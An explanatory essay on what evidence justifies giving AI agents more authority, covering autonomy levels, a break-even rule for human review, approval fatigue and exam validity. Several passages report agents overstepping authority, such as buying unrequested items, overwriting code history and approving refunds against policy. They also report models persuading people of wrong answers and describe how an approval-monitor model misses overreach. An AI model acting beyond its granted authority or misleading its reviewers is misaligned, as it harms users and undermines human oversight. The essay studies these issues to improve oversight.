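# What evidence should justify giving an AI system more authority

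## Delegated authority and what evidence for it must show

Delegated authority is the set of actions an AI system may take on someone's behalf without asking first, and the limits on those actions. A customer-service program that may refund up to $50 on its own has much less of it than a driverless taxi. Human organisations have long delegated authority to different degrees, for example by letting a clerk approve stationery purchases but requiring a director to approve the purchase of a building. Deciding how much an AI system may do unsupervised, and on what evidence, became a pressing problem when companies began to sell agents, which are systems that use a language model to operate software tools that send messages, change code or move money.

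### Authority, capability and access

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and access is what its passwords and software connections let it do. People often mistake one or the other for authority. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out that having one of the three does not imply having the others: a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and an organisation can give a weak model broad credentials. In one of their examples, the instruction "Handle my travel" gives a system some authority but does not specify a spending limit, whether a non-refundable fare is acceptable, or who may see the traveller's identity documents.

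An agent that holds the traveller's card number has the access to buy any of those fares, but the payment record does not show whether it had the authority. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports from a banking conference that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. An agent that uses its access to do something nobody authorised has taken an out-of-scope action, whether or not any harm follows.

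### How authority widens

Delegated authority varies most obviously by kind of action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts actions into those an agent may carry out alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. The paper's hospital agent, which prepares patients for discharge, may read charts and compare medication lists by itself. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order.

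Resources and money are a separate matter, because the same action can be trivial or ruinous depending on the sum. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) has the example of a grant that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, after which the permission lapses by itself. (Rules for renewing and withdrawing authority come up later, with the licensing proposals.)

Another dimension is reversibility. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for tighter control over actions that can't be undone, contrasting drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. It also distinguishes continuous monitoring from periodic and event-triggered monitoring, so the frequency of human checks is a separate dimension. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines several of these dimensions in one rule: the agent hands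 the decision to a person if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a set budget.

An organisation can expand an agent's authority on one dimension while restricting it on another. A shop might stop requiring approval for each refund and at the same time halve the largest refund the agent may give. Evidence that justifies more authority on one dimension does not automatically justify it on another. A hospital can infer very little from a year of flawless chart-reading about whether the agent should sign discharge orders.

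### Five levels of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose five levels of human involvement, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate the levels with a research report on the economics of AI, but a trip to a cousin's wedding in another city also works as an example.

1. Operator. The user looks up trains and hotels and does the choosing. The agent suggests a search, or summarises a hotel's cancellation terms when the user clicks for it.
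2. Collaborator. The agent compares trains while the user rings the cousin about hotels. Both add to one plan, and the user can take over a half-finished booking at any point.
3. Consultant. The agent plans the trip and makes the bookings, but keeps coming back with questions: early train or late, near the church or near the station? The user can answer, pause the work or ask for changes, and may have no way to take the controls directly.
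4. Approver. The agent picks the train and the hotel. It contacts the user only when it cannot get further, or needs a password, or needs a sign-off on something consequential such as a non-refundable fare.
5. Observer. The tickets arrive. The user could have read the activity log along the way or pressed an emergency off-switch, and had no other control.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a choice the developer makes, separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at level 1, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can do sums all day unsupervised. The levels therefore measure only one dimension of authority. A level 5 agent in a sealed test environment may hold less authority, in any sense relevant to managing risk, than a level 4 agent with access to the company bank account.

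The difference between levels 4 and 5 is also smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues worry about rubber-stamping, and a user who clicks "approve" without reading has an approver's responsibility but only an observer's control. They also allow that human involvement can make the result worse, for instance when the material is too complex for the user to follow. Whether a human check is worth having therefore needs to be determined case by case.

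### Signals, and two ways to be wrong

A signal is anything observable that a decision-maker treats as evidence of how a system will perform, such as fluent prose, an exam mark, or six months without complaints. Its predictive validity is how strongly it is associated with later performance in the work itself. Suppose a firm ranks twenty agents by a test score, sets them all to work on refunds, and then ranks them by how many refunds they get right. The score has high predictive validity for refunds if the two rankings agree closely, and none if they agree no better than chance, however hard the test was.

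Low validity occurs in practice. Zhu and Cai discuss a 2025 study by Mandal and colleagues of AI agents that ran an atomic force microscope, an instrument that maps surfaces with a very fine tip. Agents that answered questions about the field well did not reliably do well at lab work, and the agents sometimes departed from their instructions. Zhu and Cai conclude that a higher benchmark score should not automatically allow an agent to take more actions, and that a more capable agent may deserve less authority where its actions are hard for people to verify.

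An organisation that relies on a poor signal may give an AI system too much authority, so that failures a reviewer would have stopped reach customers or patients. It may also give too little, and pay people to approve thousands of actions that were fine. This second error is rarely reported because nothing visibly breaks, but it wastes wages and causes delays. To weigh the two errors, somebody has to put a price on each.

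### When checking stops paying

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Amazon Web Services already sells customer-service agents that can do this, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Let p be the share of refunds the agent gets wrong and c the cost of one wrong refund. Let r be the cost of a person reviewing one refund before it goes out, and d the share of wrong refunds the reviewer catches.

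If the agent acts alone, errors cost the shop p × c per refund on average. With review, the shop pays r every time and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses, so the bill is r + p × (1 − d) × c. Acting alone is cheaper when

p × c < r + p × (1 − d) × c

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves p × d × c < r, which is the same as

p < r / (d × c)

Review is worth having, in other words, only if the failures it catches would have cost more than the reviewing. With r = $2 the break-even failure rates are these:

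| Cost of a wrong refund (c) | Reviewer catches every failure (d = 1) | Reviewer catches half (d = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1% | 2% |
| $20,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

An agent with a failure rate of, say, 0.5% should act alone on $200 cases but not on $20,000 cases. The same rule can be used to set a spending limit. If a wrong refund costs the shop about its face value, and the agent's error rate is the same for refunds of every size, a $2 review that catches every error pays for itself only on refunds above $400. The shop can let the agent issue smaller refunds alone and send the rest to a person.

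As the right-hand column shows, a worse reviewer doubles the failure rate at which the agent may act alone, even though the agent has not improved. At p = 2% and c = $200, a perfect reviewer cuts the expected cost per refund from $4 to $2, while a reviewer who catches half the failures leaves it at $4. Sometimes both options are too expensive. With c = $20,000, p = 5% and a reviewer who catches half the failures, the expected cost per refund is $1,000 without review and $502 with it. The rule favours review, but a sensible shop would not use the agent for those refunds.

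The statistician W. Edwards Deming applied the same reasoning to factory parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out his version, which is the rule above with d = 1. In one of his examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each incoming circuit, and a bad one cost $30 to repair later, so testing broke even at a defect rate of 1%. The actual rate was 0.015%, so by testing every circuit the firm lost a net $17.76 per television, the same kind of loss that comes from withholding too much authority.

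Unlike Deming's inspectors, people who review AI agents miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants built small programs with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the visible checks did not catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, so d was about 0.39. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. With a d of 0.39, break-even for the $200 refund would be roughly 2.5%. This estimate may not apply to refund clerks, since the study tested people on programming, and even within the study d ranged from 0.08 on one task to 0.75 on another.

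The value of d can also depend on what the reviewer has just seen. In the same study, participants caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one in eleven when correct work came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern holds, d probably falls as agents get better, because a reviewer who sees only good work stops looking. Better displays may not raise d much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the screen people use to check a web-browsing agent, and their twelve participants found errors faster with no meaningful gain in accuracy. In the rule's terms, the redesign lowered r but left d roughly unchanged.

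Reviewers can also add mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes a variant of the rule in which a fixed share of cases is still wrong after review. If that share is 0.5%, reviewing the $200 refunds is worth its cost only when the agent's failure rate exceeds 1.5%. If the agent's failure rate is below 0.5%, review makes the results worse even if it is free.

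The shop can find r in its own accounts, estimate c, and measure d by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. The evidence about the agent must establish p, its failure rate on these refunds under these conditions. A test that ranks agents perfectly still doesn't establish p, because the best of twenty agents may fail 3% of the time. The shop also needs evidence that the agent keeps to its limits, since a low p on $200 refunds doesn't protect the shop if the agent starts issuing $20,000 ones. Showing that p is as low as 0.01% is far harder than showing that it is as low as 1%, and the section on track records discusses how many clean cases would be enough.

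Underestimating p can lose more money than overestimating it. Needless review wastes at most r, here $2 a refund. The loss from undeserved authority has no such limit. At p = 10% and c = $200, skipping a perfect review loses a net $18 a refund. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, finds a similar asymmetry in a model where the worker chooses how long to check. When finding a defect takes five minutes on average, believing the AI is ten times more accurate than it is loses up to 33.5 minutes a task, while believing it is ten times less accurate loses about 7. Lijo also ran an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. When given an error rate ten times too low, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate, and it passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none.

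### What the rule leaves out

Delay is the simplest omission. If a refund waits two days for a reviewer and the wait costs the shop $3 in goodwill, the true r is $5, and break-even on a $200 failure rises from 1% to 2.5%. Where waiting does real damage, as with a patient who runs out of medicine, the loss from a needless review is more than a couple of dollars.

Rare disasters, by contrast, lower the break-even failure rate. The rule uses an average cost, and much of that average can come from events that nobody has seen yet. Suppose one wrong refund in 10,000 exposes a flaw that costs the shop $5 million. That adds $500 to the average cost of a failure, which raises c to about $700 and lowers break-even from 1% to just under 0.3%. A small shop could not survive a $5 million loss, so a hard cap on what the agent can do would suit it better than a rule based on averages.

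An agent's failures can also occur together. If it misreads a refund policy, it can repeat the error with every customer before anyone notices, whereas a human clerk who misreads the policy affects only one till. Suja Viswesan, a vice president at IBM, described in Digital Today a customer-service agent that approved refunds against policy. When unreviewed errors feed into later unreviewed actions, reviewing either every action or none is no longer the best policy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example where the harm from one action is only a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. Deming's rule also assumed a stable process under continuous monitoring, as Papadakis stressed in 1985, and an agent is not a stable process if its developer swaps the underlying model overnight.

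The most important omission may be whose losses to include in c. When a shop wrongly refuses a refund, the customer loses money that day and the shop loses nothing. If the shop counts only its own losses, c will be too low and the agent will get more authority than it should. Lijo notes that the harm from a missed error often falls on someone other than the person who skipped the check. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people an agent affects from the person who delegates to it, because the affected people never agreed to the arrangement. They argue that those people need notice, a way to contest what happened, and a remedy.

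## What users and organisations go by today

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, can see from its usage logs when people stop checking an agent. Its coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file, and users can switch the questions off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. Users also interrupt more as they gain experience. Those with around 10 sessions break in on 5% of turns, and more experienced users on around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

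### Trust or habit

Anthropic reads the rise in auto-approval as a steady build-up of trust. New users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so auto-approval and interruptions rise together. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives this reading some support. Each instruction from a user who showed expert knowledge of the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, meaning there was hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. A Claude model graded both expertise and success from transcripts, so the numbers are rough, but people who know their subject do seem to delegate more and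 get more out of it. These findings are about users, so a firm can't infer from an expert's habits that the agent should have the same freedom when a novice is in charge.

The less flattering explanation is approval fatigue, in which people face so many requests that they stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for replacing permission prompts, and reports that users accept 93% of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all much alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." These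 findings may understate carelessness, because they rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour and people seldom exaggerate how careless they are.

Users who tire of permission prompts can also give an agent more authority without deciding to. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small test of a new permission design, 13 of 16 participants said they use "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts. In the conventional design used for comparison, that click gave the agent unrestricted use of the tool. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had auto-approval switched on.

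An approval rate of 93% fits both explanations. If 93 requests in 100 are harmless, an attentive user would accept 93. The rise in auto-approval is also ambiguous. Many people who were disappointed with the agent will have stopped using it before their 750th session, which could raise the average even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic adds that its default settings steer new users towards manual approval, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

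An experimenter has to know beforehand which requests should be refused in order to tell trust from inattention. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a scripted agent through a simulated day. The day's errands required 11 of the agent's 18 actions, and the other seven were out of scope, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who ruled on every action separately approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. They were therefore paying some attention, but their d in the refund rule, the share of failures a reviewer catches, was only about 0.6. The conditions were also easy, since every action was described in plain words and the whole study took about eleven minutes. Some of the approvals were surely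 deliberate, as 30 of 34 people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, whereas only 12 of 34 let the agent read private messages.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then saw fewer prompts than the people who ruled on every action (10.9 on average against 18), but approved 66.8% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. If the number of prompts explained careless approval, they should have refused more. Perhaps people who have written rules assume that the rules have already filtered out the bad requests. The comparison is rough, because Yan assigned some of this group without randomising and its members saw only the requests that their own rules left for them to decide. Participants felt about equally in control under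 every design, so that feeling is a poor guide to how much control a person has.

### What experience can teach

Trust that grows with use is useful only if the user finds out when the agent was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They had people discuss puzzles in science, logic and probability with a language model, which they told which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong one with others. The researchers then measured whether it could change the participant's mind in a fifth conversation.

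When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, so the model that had always been wrong did no worse. Participants tended to rely heavily on the model from the beginning and cut back only when they saw it make mistakes. Even with feedback, in one experiment where the last question was the one each participant felt least sure about, a model that had already given four wrong answers still persuaded 61% of participants, compared with the roughly 40% expected by chance.

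This kind of feedback varies a lot between jobs. A programmer can run the code, and Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test and review, whereas checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. A programmer's decision to auto-approve after 750 sessions may therefore be real evidence about the agent, but the same decision is very weak evidence when it comes from someone who has an agent summarise contracts and never learns which summaries were wrong.

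Experience is only part of what practitioners go by. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% were more willing to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor, and 31.8% watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably. Larger shares cared about the limits on the action: 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access, 82.2% to grant permission in an isolated environment, and 81.3% to grant it when the agent's reach had clear bounds. These limits are sensible to care about because they can reduce the harm a failure does, even when a programmer cannot estimate how often the agent fails.

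### Does permission lag behind ability?

Anthropic draws a bolder conclusion from its logs, that users give models less latitude than the models can handle. It offers three pieces of evidence. First, the longest uninterrupted turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth, and Anthropic reasons that it would have jumped when new models came out if ability had been the constraint. Second, METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Third, among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

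METR's estimate is a poor basis for the conclusion because it refers to tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. In the refund example, an agent that fails half the time should not act alone on cases of $200 or more. Anthropic itself says the two measures are not directly comparable, since METR's hours describe how long a task would take a human and the turn lengths describe how long the agent ran. The median turn was around 45 seconds, and a short turn may just mean a short task. The staff figures are better evidence because people stepped in less and got better results, although a Claude model judged the success and the people worked at the company that built the tool. Anthropic sells these agents, so it gains when customers delegate more to them. It may still be right about code, where users can test a change and undo it, but its evidence comes overwhelmingly from software.

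### How organisations decide that an agent is ready

Firms can measure an agent more thoroughly than a single user can before giving it more authority, but few seem to do so. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had one in production or in a pilot, and interviewed 20 teams in depth. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring the agent in use, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. In the survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's output, and 52% used another language model to judge it. Only 39% compared the agent with the software or employees it was meant to replace or assist.

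There are good reasons for some of this. Teams in regulated fields reported that no public data existed and that building a test set took months. Mistakes by an AI agent handling insurance may come to light only later, as a financial loss or a delayed approval for a patient. So the teams limited what the agent could do. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and in 47% it ran for fewer than five. One team let its agent diagnose faults and write reports but not touch the live system. Others required the agent's changes to pass automatic checks in a sealed copy of the system first. About half of the agents served the firm's own employees, and interviewees explained that errors did less harm there and an expert was nearby.

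Like the surveyed programmers, these firms limit the damage a failure can do because they don't know the failure rate. When they want to relax those limits, their main evidence is the judgement of the people who review the agent's work, but reviewers miss some errors. Suppose an agent gets 5% of cases wrong and its reviewers catch 39% of the errors, as the programmers did in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. The firm will record a failure rate of about 2%. If the reviewers tire and catch only 20%, the recorded rate will drop to 1% and the agent will appear to have improved.

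Vendors including Accenture, Amazon, Google, IBM and SAP supported the survey with gifts, and some of its authors work at IBM and the bank Intesa Sanpaolo. The respondents came largely through the researchers' own networks and events, only 31 of them answered the question about evaluation methods, and all the data are from April to November 2025. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The finding that teams tightly restrict agents because they can't measure them well is better supported, since it appears in the interviews as well as the survey.

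### Fluency, length and a confident tone

When nobody has measured an AI system's performance, people judge it by how its work reads. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) studied an assistant for literature reviews and found that 22 of 63 users rated their trust in its unchecked summaries at 4 or 5 out of 5 after only a short session. The paper suggests that fluent, confident, well-structured output may make users less inclined to check it, though it did not test this.

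*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) reports a study in which 301 participants estimated the probability that a language model's answers were right. Each participant saw 40 exam and trivia questions, along with the model's answers and explanations. The researchers also recorded the model's internal confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer and which users don't normally see.

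They then compared how well each set of numbers separated right answers from wrong ones. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the participants, going by the explanations, scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models therefore carried a fair amount of information about which of their answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of it reached readers through the explanations.

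In a further experiment, the researchers had models open with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence, and people trusted the answer less with each step down. Length affected trust independently of tone. For one model, people trusted answers with long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than those with short ones (34 words), and trusted both more than answers with only a statement of certainty of about nine words. The extra text did not help people to spot errors, though, as the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

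The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are old now, but the better writing of newer models has probably not reduced the problem. Jones and colleagues used the later GPT-4.5, and in their first experiment it persuaded people of false answers 82% of the time and of true ones 76%, with no reliable difference between the two. A conversation with the model was also far more persuasive than a single line stating which answer it recommended, even though the recommendation was the same kind of evidence in both cases.

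Readers have reason to take fluency as a sign of knowledge, because among people it often is one. To use invented figures, suppose a consultant is right 80% of the time, and explains things clearly in 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. A clear explanation is then three times as likely with a right answer as with a wrong one, so it raises the probability that the answer is right from 80% to about 92%. If a language model is also right 80% of the time, but writes clearly in 98% of right answers and 97% of wrong ones, a clear explanation raises the probability only to about 80.2%. A model can write clearly when it is wrong because it learns to write by predicting text, and predicting what a good explanation looks like does not require the explanation to be true. Developers then train models further on responses that people rate highly, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026),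 in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, suspect that this makes one-sided explanations more persuasive.

A partial remedy is to make the model's tone reflect its confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence, so that participants read "I am not sure" when that confidence was low, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers simulated this by selecting from responses they had already collected, and participants' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate. The remedy also depends on the model having a usable internal estimate of its confidence. The section on repeated-run tests discusses whether agents on long tasks have one.

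### When an explanation helps the checker

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises a rule of thumb from research on explanations, which is that an explanation stops people from accepting bad advice only if it makes checking easier, or more worthwhile, than trusting. In the refund example, showing the delivery date next to the relevant line of the refund policy helps because the clerk can compare the two in seconds, whereas a paragraph assuring the clerk that the customer qualifies does not help. Showing the date and the policy together reduces the effort of the review, r, and may also raise d.

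Palod and colleagues compared several kinds of explanation on hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
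|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper's figures don't quite support its conclusion that reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers, raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The traces helped people recognise right answers but didn't change how often they accepted wrong ones. The argument for the answer raised both rates, as one would expect from the paper, and arguments for and against helped people most in rejecting errors. But each row is based on only 25 people and about a hundred judgements of wrong answers, so gaps of four or seven points could easily be due to chance.

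Showing people relevant source passages seems to be a safer way to help them check an AI system's answers than giving them written explanations. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked answers against a PDF with no aid, with relevant passages picked out for them, or with an explanation written by a language model. Both aids made checking faster without making it less accurate overall. But the explanations made people rely on the AI more, which was associated with poorer detection of its errors, while the passages made them rely on it less. For more complex answers, such as summaries and lists, people were slightly less accurate with either aid than with the PDF alone, so someone checking a summary may still have to read the document.

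Most permission prompts fall well short of the rule of thumb. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Salerno and colleagues recommend that a prompt state whether and how the action can be undone.

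Anthropic has gone further in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model does most of the approving. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not what the agent writes about them. The engineers didn't want the agent to talk it into a bad decision, and it did worse when they let it read the agent's messages and the output of its tools. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but mistaken something the user had said for consent. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement on having no checks, but possibly a step back for users who actually read every approval prompt.

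## Factual recall and professional examinations

A confident explanation is weak evidence that whoever gave it knows the subject, so professions have long required people to earn a credential in two parts. The first is an examination, which samples knowledge. A candidate who does well on a few hundred questions probably knows much of what the examination left out. The second is supervised practice, which tests whether the candidate can use that knowledge on real cases while someone senior is there to catch mistakes. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing examinations, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), but those scores cover only the first part of the credential.

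### What examinations predict about doctors

Canadian doctors who qualified in the early 1990s sat a written paper with about 450 multiple-choice questions and 36 to 40 clinical problems, which asked only for the decisions where an error could affect the patient. After at least a year of further training, they took a clinical skills examination, in which they questioned and examined people playing patients while other doctors marked them. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) followed 3,424 of these doctors through their first 2 to 12 years of practice. Regulators in Ontario and Quebec upheld 696 complaints against them, and 17.1% of the doctors had at least one.

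Lower multiple-choice scores weakly predicted more complaints. A score two standard deviations lower, roughly the distance from the top sixth of candidates to the bottom sixth, was associated with a 25% higher complaint rate. The same drop was associated with a 38% higher rate for the communication score and a 51% higher rate for the clinical-decision score. Scores for taking a history and examining the patient did not predict complaints. More than half of the upheld complaints concerned attitude or communication, so complaints are a poor measure of medical skill. When the researchers counted only complaints about quality of care, the clinical-decision score predicted them even better, and the link with multiple-choice scores could have been due to chance.

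Other studies have compared doctors' licensing scores with patient deaths. *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care* (Norcini and colleagues, 2014) examined 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure, all treated by doctors who had trained abroad. Each standard deviation increase in a doctor's score on the clinical knowledge part of the US licensing examination was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) found 6% lower odds of death per standard deviation among 150,907 patients. Some of the researchers on the 2025 study work for the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps to run the examination. About 2.7% of the patients in that study died, and 6% lower odds would correspond to a death rate of about 2.5%.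 Differences between doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variation in deaths, which limits how much any test of doctors could predict.

In one study, doctors' examination scores predicted patient deaths better than ratings from supervised practice, which might be expected to be the better guide. *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2024) compared 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors across 455,120 hospital stays, allowing for differences between hospitals. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the certification examination were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of those in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Supervisors' ratings at the end of training, including their ratings of knowledge, were not associated with deaths or readmissions.

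Those ratings do predict patient complaints. In *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) studied 9,340 doctors and found that those whom supervisors had rated below target for professionalism and communication drew more complaints in their first year of unsupervised practice. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports a similar link between supervisors' ratings and patients' ratings of their doctors. Examinations and supervisors' ratings therefore seem to measure different things, and a profession that dropped either would lose information that the other doesn't supply.

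### What predicts performance in other jobs

Hiring researchers have studied the same question across many occupations. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-estimated how strongly common selection methods correlate with job performance, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares the new figures with the standard ones from 1998. The last column below converts each new correlation into the chance that someone who scores in the top half also performs in the top half, assuming scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

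| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Top-half scorer performs in top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job-knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

A coin toss would score 50%, so even the best method leaves a lot of room for error. Results also vary widely around the average from one setting to another. For structured interviews, where every candidate faces the same planned questions, the correlation is above 0.18 in about nine settings out of ten, so an employer can't count on more than that. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods built around the particular job do better on average than tests of general traits.

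Much of the drop in the estimates since 1998 comes from revising one statistical correction. If a firm hires only high scorers, its staff all have similar scores, and the test looks less predictive among them than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjusted their correlations upwards. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the firm had mostly not chosen by that test, so the adjustment was too large. The studies of doctors may still have the problem of similar scores, because nearly everyone in them had passed the licensing exams. They show what a better pass predicts, but may understate what a fail would have predicted.

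Experience, which employers routinely ask for, predicts very little. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, pooled 44 samples with 11,785 workers and found a correlation of 0.06 between experience before hiring and performance afterwards. Experience in similar tasks or jobs did hardly better, at 0.07, although experience helped somewhat more when people had just started. A vendor's statement that its agent has spent two years in hundreds of firms is a signal of the same kind, since it reports exposure and leaves out the results. (Counted results are another matter, and the section on track records deals with them.)

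### Why a model's score may mean less

These correlations all come from people who had a great deal in common before they took the test. Every doctor in the Canadian study had been through medical school, and each could presumably tell when a patient was confused, ask again, and remember the answer the next day. The examination did not need to test these abilities because every candidate had them. If a language model passes the same examination, we still do not know whether it has any of them.

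People sometimes make this argument by saying that humans who score well also tend to have abilities the exam doesn't measure. The Canadian figures give that version only limited support. Communication scores had a correlation of just 0.10 with multiple-choice scores, so more knowledgeable doctors were barely more likely to be good with patients. A human pass is informative mostly because even the weakest doctor who passes shares a common background with the others. With a model, an employer has to check each part of that background separately.

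A typical examination question also gives the candidate the patient's symptoms, history and test results, which a practising doctor has to gather. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that history-taking alone provides the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses. The list of possible answers helps the candidate too. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations, concludes that most of models' accuracy on such questions comes from exploiting the answer choices.

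The exam questions may have been in the model's training data, since past papers and revision guides circulate widely online. A human who had seen the paper beforehand would be disqualified. Suppose a model has seen 40% of the questions and gets 98% of those right, but only 60% of the rest. It will score about 75% on the exam, but only about 60% on new questions. Examiners can guard against this by writing new questions and keeping them private, but even a new question sets out the problem in a tidy paragraph, which professional work often doesn't.

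### Chatbots that pass and users who don't benefit

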